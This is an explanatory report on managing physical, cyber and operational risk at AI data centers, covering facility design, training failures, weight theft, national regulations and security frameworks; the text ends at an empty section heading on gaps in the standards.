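# Managing physical, cyber and operational risk at AI data centers

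## What an AI data center contains and what can go wrong there

An AI data center is a facility built or adapted to train artificial intelligence (AI) models or run them for users. It contains thousands of accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations, such as graphics processing units, or GPUs), along with the power supply, cooling, networks and staff that keep them running. The company that runs the facility, called the operator, has to guard against theft, attack, accidents and breakdowns, and governments increasingly ask how it does so.

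The biggest sites can draw as much electricity as a large city. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computers at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. San Diego averages about 800 MW. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

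### From the fence to the chip

The *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* from NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, describes an example site covering 157 acres. Its building has just under a million square feet of floor space and four computing halls, which hold 1,536 racks (tall cabinets of computers) and 110,592 GPUs. Real sites vary, but most have the same main parts as this one.

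Visitors and staff enter past a guardhouse and collect badges. Near the entrance, staff work around the clock in three control rooms, one for monitoring the networks, one for security, and one for power and cooling.

Transmission lines carry electricity at more than 100,000 volts to a substation on the site, where transformers step down the voltage. This grid connection is the hardest part of the data center for an operator to replace. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) reports that a new data center project takes about seven years from planning to grid connection in Virginia and ten in Amsterdam or Tokyo, and that delivery times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. A data center can also disturb the grid. When 1,500 MW of data center load dropped off the eastern US grid, the grid's frequency and voltage rose.

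The site has backup power in case the supply through the substation fails. Diesel or gas generators can run for long periods but need time to start, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with its electronics, covers the gap. Ordinary data centers usually protect all their computers with a UPS. NVIDIA's design protects the central network and its cooling this way, but not the main GPU load. The generators also mainly serve the central systems, which the design aims to keep available 99.999% of the time, allowing about five minutes of downtime a year. A site-wide battery may power the GPUs through a short interruption, but its size depends on the project. An operator who follows this layout in effect accepts that a grid failure may stop the GPUs, the most expensive machines in the building, and plans to restart them from saved work.

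The cooling system carries heat away from the chips through a series of liquid loops. In the first loop, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and absorbs their heat. A coolant distribution unit, which is a heat exchanger with pumps, transfers the heat to a separate water loop, which carries it to chillers and to outdoor coolers that blow air across finned tubes. The newest generation of racks has no fans, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. These chips have no other way to shed heat if the liquid stops flowing.

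The control systems that run all this equipment are called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) in the racks. They open valves, start generators and raise alarms. NVIDIA now offers software that passes power and cooling signals between OT and IT, so that the computers can adjust their work to the state of the building. This saves energy but adds a connection that the operator must defend, because an intruder who reaches the power or cooling controls can stop the computers without logging in to them.

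Each current NVIDIA rack holds 72 GPUs, connected so closely that they work like one large accelerator. The cluster network joins the halls into a single machine. The building's shape depends on this network because its links may not exceed 500 meters. Another network connects customers, and a separate management network carries administrators' commands. Fast storage holds the training data and the saved copies of models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, sorts these computing parts into four zones and leaves the site, the building, OT, suppliers and staff to separate work.

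### Training, inference and the price of one fault

A model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. The training software gives each group of accelerators a different portion of the data, and each group calculates how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors on that portion. The groups then exchange these corrections, average them, apply the same update and begin the next step. A training run repeats this for weeks or months.

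No accelerator can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so one failed chip can hold up all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year. A server with eight of them would run for two and a half years, on average, between failures, but NVIDIA's example site would have about fifteen failures a day. This is consistent with Guo and Tomlinson, who report that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that a single failed server can halt a run that lasts several weeks.

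Operators limit the damage from a fault by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model in training from which the run can restart. After a fault, every accelerator in the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint plus the time needed to restart. If 100,000 accelerators each lose half an hour, the total loss is 50,000 accelerator-hours, or nearly six years of work for one accelerator.

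Some faults are worse because they don't interrupt training. In silent data corruption, a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The averaging step can spread that result to every copy of the model, and the next checkpoint saves it. Restarting from a checkpoint helps only if somebody works out when the errors began.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. It needs far fewer accelerators per job than training, and software can often send a request to another machine when one fails, so a single fault does less damage. But users are waiting, and attackers can reach the service from outside. Guo and Tomlinson note that attackers can slow the service for everyone by writing requests that demand unusually heavy computation. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes training as drawing power in bursts, straining the cooling most and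 being hard to move elsewhere, while inference draws power steadily and moves more easily. An operator who loses a site may therefore be able to shift some inference to another one, but a large training run will probably have to wait. Many sites do both kinds of work at once, and not every training run fills a building.

### How it differs from an ordinary data center

Most data centers run databases, websites and office software, and their racks draw much less power than AI racks. The Uptime Institute, which studies and certifies data centers, asked operators about their typical rack in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). The average was about 11 kilowatts (kW), or 7.8 kW without a handful of very dense sites, and the most common answer was 4–5 kW. Three quarters of operators had no rack as high as 30 kW. AFCOM, an association of data center professionals,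 put the average at 27 kW in its 2026 report, so these averages depend a good deal on who answers.

Current AI racks are designed for far more power than either figure. For its Vera Rubin model, NVIDIA uses 227 kW per rack as a planning figure in one document and allows up to 330 kW in another. Both are design limits, and actual consumption depends on the workload. Even 227 kW is about twenty times the Uptime average. Air cannot remove that much heat. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20–30 kW per rack. An operator converting an ordinary building therefore has to bring pipes, pumps and liquid to the racks, which creates a risk of leaks beside live electrical equipment.

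Network traffic also differs from that in an ordinary data center, where servers exchange data mostly for separate jobs and a short delay does little harm. In training, thousands of accelerators repeatedly exchange data at the same moment. Within a rack, each Vera Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with the others, according to NVIDIA. Security staff cannot inspect traffic at that rate the way they would inspect office email, and Guo and Tomlinson count monitoring and logging among the hard problems of these sites. Because the accelerators work in step, their power demand also rises and falls together.

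Value can also be more concentrated in an AI data center than in an ordinary one, which holds the records of many businesses, spread over many systems. A model developer may have most of its value in a few files of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without spending months training it. Some developers publish their weights, which makes theft of those models a minor concern, but tampering is still a risk.

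### Who owns, runs and uses it

A landlord owns the land and the building, and often the power and cooling systems. The operator runs the facility. A cloud provider owns computers and rents out their capacity. A model developer trains models and usually owns the weights. A tenant is any customer that rents space or computing capacity, so a cloud provider can be a landlord's tenant and also have its own tenants. The tenants' equipment can be worth more than the building. In its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026), the property company JLL expects new data centers to add $1.2 trillion in real estate value between 2026 and 2030, and tenants to spend another $1–2 trillion on IT equipment to fill them.

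One company may hold all these roles. Epoch AI lists Meta as both owner and user of its Prometheus site, so the same management decides on the fences, the pumps and the models. At New Carlisle, the cloud provider Amazon owns the site and controls the building and the machines, while the AI developer Anthropic uses the site and has its models on Amazon's hardware. The chain can also be longer. Start Campus is building a campus at Sines in Portugal, where Epoch AI lists the cloud company Nscale as owner and Microsoft as user, and Microsoft has its own customers.

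When several parties share a data center, each lacks some information that the others have. In colocation, where tenants install their own computers in a landlord's building, the operator generally cannot see how busy those computers are. Donnellan and colleagues found that only 22% of colocation providers collect that figure, because they would have to ask their clients for it. Tenants, in turn, cannot easily check the generators. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and operators want protection from malicious code that a tenant might bring in. Contracts divide responsibility among the parties but leave gaps, which a later section covers.

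### The vocabulary of risk

Risk is the possibility of loss, and risk managers judge each possible loss by its likelihood, or how often they expect it to happen, and its consequence, or how much harm it would do. The Uptime survey provides a rough starting point for judging the risk of breakdowns. In the past three years, 47% of respondents had suffered an outage with some impact, and a tenth of those, or about one in twenty of all respondents, called their worst one serious or severe. Power problems were the leading cause. Most of these were ordinary data centers, so the figures may not apply well to sites with different machines and less backup power.

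A control is a safeguard that lowers the likelihood or the consequence of a failure. Residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place. For example, if losing one cooling pump would stop a hall, the operator can install one more pump than the hall needs, an arrangement called N+1. A single pump failure then does not stop the hall. Two pumps may still fail together, perhaps because they share a faulty controller or because a technician closes the wrong valve, and the operator must decide whether to pay for further protection or accept that residual risk.

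Security specialists try to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, such as model weights or a customer's data. Integrity means that data, models and machines are correct and that nobody has altered them without permission. Availability means that the service works when people need it. These aims can conflict. For example, storing checkpoints at a second site improves availability but puts confidentiality at greater risk, because a thief could steal them from either site.

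Losses can start in the physical plant, in software or in the way people run the site. For example, a leak that ruins one 227 kW Vera Rubin rack would destroy nearly $7 million of hardware, based on Epoch AI's average of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt. That figure excludes the cost of interrupted work.

An attacker can cause a cyber loss without entering the building. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to a public software library. Developers who installed a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, also received the package, which copied files and login keys from their machines.

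Song and colleagues describe an operational failure in Dallas, where data centers ran on UPS batteries after a severe power disturbance. The batteries ran down before normal supply returned, and the computers lost power.

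## What governments ask and require of operators

In September 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked operators how they protect their data centers. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, published the questions in its *Request For Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security* (2024), which created no legal duties. Several governments have since imposed legal requirements, but in the United States most security rules for private AI data centers are still voluntary or come from their contracts.

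### The American inquiry of 2024

NTIA put eleven questions to the industry, four of them mainly about security. In Question 5, on suppliers, it asked how operators keep counterfeit or untrusted parts out of their buildings, how they audit equipment and vet vendors, and how they would cope with a disruption, for example with backup generators that can run for up to 30 days. In Question 8, on customer data and incidents, it asked which controls operators had, how they and their customers divide responsibility for security, how they respond to breaches, and what stops them from doing better. The obstacles it suggested included competitive pressure and a lack of demand for security.

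In Question 9, NTIA asked about frontier models, which it defined as models more powerful overall than any yet released. It asked whether data centers had adopted new physical or cyber measures for these models, and whether requirements should become stricter as models become more powerful. It also asked whether operators could afford to keep frontier models on physically separate infrastructure, and whether they had any economic or technical reason not to encrypt the weights at all times, including while the chips are using them. In Question 10, NTIA asked how operators train staff, which certificates they value, and how much access they give to red teams (outside specialists who simulate an attack).

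NTIA (2024) counted 58 written comments that November and promised to use them in a report with policy recommendations. No such report seems to have followed. A new administration took office two months later and published its own plans.

The comment from INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include data center operators, cloud companies and AI developers, is mostly about growth. INCOMPAS asked for a modern grid, faster permits, state tax exemptions and quicker approval of undersea cables, and it warned of a shortage of electricians. It also wrote that supply chain shortages depend on general demand and could delay projects. It skipped question 5, so it did not explain how its members vet suppliers or detect counterfeit parts.

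One comment out of 58 cannot represent the industry, but it illustrates a weakness of open inquiries. Responses were voluntary, and a trade association will naturally write about the obstacles it wants the government to remove. Operators also have good reason not to publish details of their defences. NTIA accepted confidential submissions, but these inform only the government, not tenants or the public.

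### US policy since the inquiry

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommends that the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST work with industry to create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The plan argues that the government will probably use AI with some of its most sensitive data, so the sites that run the models must be able to resist attacks by the most capable states. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies and puts no duty on private operators. The standards are for military and intelligence work, so a commercial site would have to meet them only if it wanted that work.

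Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Department of Defense to write a framework of cyber and physical security practices for AI, covering insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft, and to add it to its procurement rules. Companies that develop, store or host AI for the department would have to comply as a condition of their contracts. The rules would not bind companies with no defense business, although a large cloud provider may find it simpler to run all its sites to one standard.

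Neither measure sets a general security requirement for AI data centers. The think tank New America observed that policymakers had mostly treated these sites as ordinary data centers and paid far more attention to their energy use than to their security. NIST has since drafted guidance for AI data centers, SP 800-239, but NIST guidance binds a private company only if a law or contract requires it. Rules on exports, foreign investment and grid connection do bind operators, and later sections cover them.

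The government had binding rules for its own data centers until recently. A 2023 law, which expired on 1 October 2026, required the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, to set minimum requirements for security, resilience and availability. *Federal Data Centers*, published in November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that none of the 21 agencies with data centers had fully met all five requirements by August. Only four fully met the requirement on information security and physical security, and only two fully met the one on availability. The remaining agencies partly met each of these requirements.

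Many agencies told GAO that they met the availability requirement but could not show that they had a process for deciding how much downtime they could tolerate. Nine claimed to use automated monitoring tools, though their documents did not always confirm this. The law specific to data centers is no longer in force, and GAO advised Congress to renew it or replace it with one that takes account of AI. Agencies must still follow FISMA, the general federal law on information security, and cloud companies that sell to them still need approval under the FedRAMP program.

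Incident reporting is the new general duty closest to taking effect for private operators. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the act to concern over major attacks, such as those on the software company SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, when the government relied on victims to come forward. The act leaves the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies and other agencies defend themselves. Once CISA's rule takes effect, covered companies will have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

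CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the CIRCIA incident reporting rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Others can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect their reports from public disclosure.

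CISA's 2024 proposal would cover a company in a critical infrastructure sector that is too large to count as a small business or that meets other criteria for its sector. If a company failed to report, CISA could demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court, but the act has no fixed fine for a missed deadline. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope and a better fit with other federal rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rules fit together.

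Duties to report cyber incidents already overlap. Defense contractors must tell the Department of Defense within 72 hours about a cyber incident that affects the department's information. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to tell investors about a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. All these duties concern cyber incidents, so none would require an operator to report a burst cooling pipe that stopped a training run, however much it cost.

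### Whether data centers should be a sector of their own

The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water and communications. Each sector has a lead federal agency, which assesses risks and helps companies respond to incidents. Most sectors also have a council through which companies deal with the government.

National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden signed in April 2024, names 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Data centers are not one of them, though New America writes that the memorandum "designated data centers as a critical part of U.S. infrastructure". They are covered through the information technology and communications sectors. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Congress that they fall partly under both. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder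 government posture for protecting data centers* reports that some experts were disappointed that the memorandum did not make cloud computing a sector.

The word "critical" causes some of the confusion. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A large data center can fit that definition even though there is no data center sector. The lack of a separate sector matters less for CIRCIA than one might expect, because the proposed rule would cover a large operator in the information technology sector anyway.

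A House subcommittee took up the question on 29 April 2026, weeks after Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the current framework does not make clear which agency should understand the risk, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack. Montgomery suggested a single sector for data centers and cloud providers, because the same companies own both. Samuel Visner, who chairs a group that shares threat information about space systems, agreed. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association, saw a benefit in a coordinating council for data centers.

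Reports of the hearing differ on whether the fourth witness, Scott Algeier, supported making data centers a separate sector. Algeier runs the information technology industry's center for sharing threat information. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that all the witnesses agreed Congress should copy the UK, which treats data centers as a separate sector, but CyberScoop writes that Algeier took no position on this. Both quote Algeier as saying that data centers are already part of the critical infrastructure discussions, and Algeier told the panel that the information-sharing center had set up a special interest group for them. These remarks sound more like a defence of the existing arrangement than a call for a new one.

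Supporters of a new sector argue that too many services depend on a few companies. Montgomery said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the market. In October 2025, a configuration error at Amazon that lasted less than a day disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies. A separate sector would have one lead agency and a plan written for data centers. But it would also divide oversight of companies that run cloud services, networks and buildings together, and they might then have to deal with three sectors instead of two. A sector designation does not by itself bring security requirements or funding.

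In his written testimony, Montgomery was more cautious than in the hearing. He recommended a new sector for space systems, but for data centers he asked only that CISA explain where they fit. He also gave reasons to doubt that CISA could take on more. CISA handles nine sectors, including the two that contain data centers. By its own assessment, 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. The president's budget proposed to cut its funding by a further $707 million and to cut the part that deals with companies by 65%. The latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015.

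In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security suspended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies legal protection when they discussed their weaknesses with officials. Industry leaders then cancelled meetings and withheld a cybersecurity working group's findings.

Things had improved somewhat by the autumn, when CISA was reportedly about to fill many of its empty posts and was setting up a new structure for working with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Companies also want legal certainty when they share information about threats, and infrastructure associations have asked Congress to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

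CISA could address Ogles's complaint without a new sector. It already leads both of the sectors concerned, so it could name one team for data centers and convene the council that Mayer wants. If it lacks the staff for that, it would not have enough to run a seventeenth sector either.

### The UK, the EU, Australia and Singapore

The UK designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*). This gave operators a government team to deal with and priority access to the security agencies, but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will add those. *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, a summary by the law firm Foot Anstey, gives thresholds of 1 MW for sites that serve other companies and 10 MW for sites that serve only their owner. Both refer to the maximum power available to the computers, excluding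 cooling. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, explains that the threshold is higher for owner-only sites because a failure there is less likely to affect services that many people use.

The government accepts that a data center's power capacity is a rough measure of its importance. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan called capacity a "proxy" and said the bill's rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites that essential services depend on.

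As introduced in November 2025, the bill requires operators to manage the risks to their systems, notify the regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours and warn affected customers. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) points out that operators' communications therefore have to work during the disruption itself. The bill sets the maximum fine for ordinary breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

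The government kept adding to the bill as it went through Parliament. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a possible power to stop operators from buying from risky vendors. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an October amendment meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026.

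The main EU law is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which covers companies that provide data center services if they have at least 50 staff or their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. They must have measures for risk analysis, incident handling, business continuity, supplier security and staff training, largely the same subjects that NTIA asks about. Directors must approve these measures and can be personally liable. A company has 24 hours to give an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours to send a notification with a first assessment, and another month to send a final report. Each country must set its maximum fine for large providers at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and for medium-sized ones at no less than €7 million or 1.4%, whichever is higher in each case. Countries had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but many were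 late, so an operator has to check the law in each country.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, also from 2022, deals with physical threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. Each country had until July 2026 to identify its critical entities. The directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties because NIS2 already requires operators to protect their systems against physical as well as cyber threats. Its main effect on a data center company is that, if a country names the company a critical entity, NIS2's stricter supervision applies to it whatever its size.

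Australia's rules depend on a data center's customers rather than its size. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers commercial data storage and processing for governments, and for other critical infrastructure when it involves business-critical data. Operators must register their assets and keep a written risk management program that covers cyber, staff, supply chain, physical and natural hazards. They must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects the asset's availability, and within 72 hours if it is less severe. Breaches carry civil penalties. More rules may follow, since *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) mentions Australia among the countries working on legislation for data centers.

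Lee describes Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament passed on 7 October 2026. Data centers whose computers need at least 10 MW will require a licence, as will cloud providers with average revenue of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. About two thirds of the country's 70 data centers meet the power threshold. Licence holders must protect their sites physically and electronically and have plans to recover from fire, flood, power cuts and faulty system settings. They must also report certain cyber incidents and service disruptions, by deadlines that codes of practice will set later. Fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore. Where the new law and the Cybersecurity Act require similar reports, operators will deal mainly with one regulator, which will pass the information on. American companies have asked for this kind of coordination under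 CIRCIA.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest fine | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CIRCIA | Companies in the 16 sectors above small-business size, or meeting sector criteria (2024 proposal) | Report cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | No fixed fine; subpoena and court action | Final rule at the White House, November 2026 |
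| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Sites from 1 MW, or from 10 MW if only the owner uses them | Manage risks; notify regulator and customers | 24 hours, then 72 hours | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Commons considered Lords' amendments, 24 November 2026 |
| EU: NIS2 | Data center service providers of medium size or larger | Ten areas of risk management; directors' approval | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for large providers | In force through national laws |
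| EU: Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Entities that each country names | Few for digital infrastructure | None added for data centers | Each country decides | In force; naming deadline July 2026 |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Commercial providers to governments and critical infrastructure; no size threshold | Register; written risk program | 12 hours or 72 hours | Civil penalties for each breach | In force |
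| Singapore: Digital Infrastructure Bill | Data centers from 10 MW; cloud providers from S$100 million in local revenue | Licence; security; continuity and recovery plans | Still to come | S$1 million or 10% of local turnover | Passed 7 October 2026; detailed rules to follow |

These laws would treat the same AI data center differently. Suppose a company trains its own models in its own 500 MW building and serves nobody else from it. The UK and Singapore would regulate the site because of its size. NIS2 does not count a private data center as a data center service, so the EU would regulate the company only if it also did something else NIS2 covers, such as selling cloud computing. Australia would probably not cover the site, because it holds no data for the government or other critical infrastructure. In the United States, the outcome would depend on the company's size and sector.

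The theft of a model is a harder case than an outage, because the service may keep running normally. A 2024 EU regulation that spells out NIS2 for digital companies addresses this. It counts the theft of a company's trade secrets, which would probably include unpublished weights, as a significant incident. For data center providers, it also counts a suspected malicious breach of data confidentiality and any compromise of physical access to the site.

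An operator with sites in several countries may as well prepare for the shortest deadline, Australia's 12 hours. The deadline usually runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident, and in a shared building the tenant may know first. A colocation provider that cannot monitor its tenants' computers needs a clause in each contract requiring the tenant to report incidents promptly.

### Mandatory rules or voluntary standards

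In the debate on the bill, Singapore's senior minister of state, Tan Kiat How, made the main argument for compulsion, which is that many services rely on the same data center, so one failure can affect them all. A company that bears only part of the loss will tend to spend too little on preventing it. This argument is strongest for sites that run services for many customers. If a site that only trains models breaks down, most of the loss falls on the owner or the developer, who already have a strong reason to prevent it. But someone who steals a powerful model from that site could use it to attack third parties. Size thresholds do not capture this risk, because a few racks holding a copy of the model's weights could fall below every megawatt limit in the table.

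Customers might insist on security even if no law required it, but they cannot easily check what they are buying. Inspection can help, and the GAO audit suggests it matters as much as the rule itself. Federal agencies had a legal duty and still reported more than they could document. Those gaps would probably have stayed hidden under a voluntary scheme with no auditor.

The case against mandatory rules is partly about cost. Two members of Singapore's parliament asked whether the bill would drive investment to rival countries, and others wanted help for older buildings. The UK government said of its existing regulations, "We regulate only where we must", in a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee thinks the UK bill is still too narrow and wants regulators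 to have enough resources to enforce it. The American experience with CISA supports at least the call for resources, since requiring operators to report does little good if nobody has time to read the reports.

The slow pace of lawmaking is a stronger objection to regulation than cost. The UK bill has been in development for more than five years, and CIRCIA's reporting duty is still not in force four years after Congress passed the act. AI hardware changes far faster. A law that prescribed particular controls in 2022 would have missed much of what an operator now has to protect, such as liquid-cooled racks that overheat if the coolant stops flowing. Singapore puts general duties in its act and leaves the details to codes that officials can revise, and the EU does something similar. The drawback is that operators have to plan and build before they know the details.

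Governments can also reward good practice instead of ordering it. Clark and colleagues describe the UK's Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, a voluntary scheme that offers "strategic" data centers quicker access to grid connections if they pass tests on matters such as the environment and local skills. A government could attach security conditions to the same reward, which would be a strong incentive where a connection takes years. American defense contracts work similarly. But a company that already has power and does not want a defense contract can ignore both incentives.

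We have little evidence yet on which approach prevents more incidents, because most of these laws are new or not in force. The case for mandatory reporting is still fairly strong. The United States relied on voluntary reports for years, and Congress concluded that they left the government with too little information. A report also costs much less than rebuilding a site. The case for requiring AI-specific controls by law, such as encrypting weights while the chips use them, is weaker for now because no standard is finished. Contracts are a more sensible place to start, since a government can test the requirements on sites that handle its own secrets before imposing them on everyone else.

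## Which risk management frameworks exist and how they fit AI workloads

Most of the laws described above require operators to manage their risks but let them choose how. Operators usually follow published frameworks, which auditors and customers already know. No single framework covers a whole AI data center, so an operator normally has to combine several. Some explain how to run a security program, while others list controls, set reliability levels for buildings or deal with AI models.

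### Running a security program

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, published in 2024, lists results that a security program should achieve, such as an up-to-date hardware inventory. It groups them under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. An operator records how fully it achieves each result now and how fully it wants to, then plans work to close the gap. Directors can understand the CSF without technical training. But it doesn't specify which controls to use, so two operators can both follow it and end up with very different protection.

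Federal agencies must use NIST's Risk Management Framework (RMF), which is applied to one system at a time. The operator works out how much harm a failure would do, selects controls to match, installs them and tests them. A senior manager then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and staff keep monitoring the system. The manager's decision is useful at an AI data center because it makes someone accountable for choices such as running GPUs without battery backup. The RMF works less well when the landlord, the cloud provider and the model developer are different companies, since each can approve only its own part.

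ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. Accredited auditors can certify a company against it, so customers often ask for the certificate. The company must justify including or excluding each of 93 reference controls, and it decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. Customers should check this scope, because a valid certificate may cover the head office but not the halls where the GPUs run.

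### Choosing controls

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and enhancements (numbered additions to a basic control). Few systems need all of them, so a companion document, SP 800-53B, offers three starting sets, called baselines, for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. The high baseline has 370 entries and the moderate one has 287. Auditors can check these entries much more easily than the broad outcomes in the CSF. However, NIST designed the catalogue with ordinary IT systems in mind, and even the high baseline leaves out some controls that matter at AI sites.

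SP 800-82 adapts the SP 800-53 control catalogue to operational technology (OT), where ordinary security tools can do damage. For example, an automatic scan that is harmless to a laptop may crash a pump controller. The guide covers building controls, but it dates from 2023 and has no specific guidance on racks that overheat when the coolant stops, or on software that links the cooling to the GPUs' workload.

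The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a Cloud Controls Matrix that assigns each control to the cloud provider, the customer or both. Its 2025 AI Controls Matrix also assigns controls to model developers and to companies that build applications on their models. These assignments help at sites where several companies share the work. Both matrices mainly cover cloud services, and only one of the AI matrix's 18 subject areas deals with the data center itself.

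### Building for reliability

The best-known reliability grades for data center buildings are the Uptime Institute's four tiers. A Tier I site has a UPS, a generator and its own cooling, but has to shut down for some maintenance. Tier II adds spare components. At Tier III, staff can take any part of the power or cooling system offline for planned work while the computers keep running. A Tier IV site also keeps running through any single unplanned failure. A site is rated at the tier of its weakest system.

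TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, has a similar four-level scale and also covers cabling, location, fire protection and physical security. The European series EN 50600 grades availability separately from physical protection, so an operator can combine modest backup power with strong protection against intruders. ISO/IEC 22237 is the international version of EN 50600.

These grades fit AI training awkwardly. The GPU halls of NVIDIA's example site, which mostly lack a UPS, would probably fall short of Tier I, while the site's central network could meet a much higher tier. A customer who insists on a Tier III building for training could pay for many batteries and generators that training hardly needs, though a public inference service may well need them. It makes more sense to grade each part of the site separately and to measure how long a training run takes to restart,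 which the tiers do not cover. None of these standards protects model weights from an intruder who logs in remotely.

### Frameworks for AI systems

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 mostly covers harms that models can cause people, such as biased decisions, leaks of private data or unsafe answers. It groups the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A model developer can use it directly, but a company that only houses the computers will find little in it to act on. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December under the name SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Older documents keep their names, so operators will meet both terms.

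The Cyber AI Profile applies the CSF to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft in December. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attackers who use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists examples such as giving each AI system its own identity and login credentials, and regularly testing backups of critical AI assets. At a training site, those backups would include checkpoints. The profile shares the CSF's limitation that an operator still has to choose the controls.

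NIST is also writing overlays, which are sets of changes that adapt a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. None is for data centers, although the overlay for developers should include some relevant controls. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay in late 2025 and later moved the date to mid-2026, but by 20 October 2026 its project page still offered only a concept paper and an outline.

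### Six gaps in the existing standards

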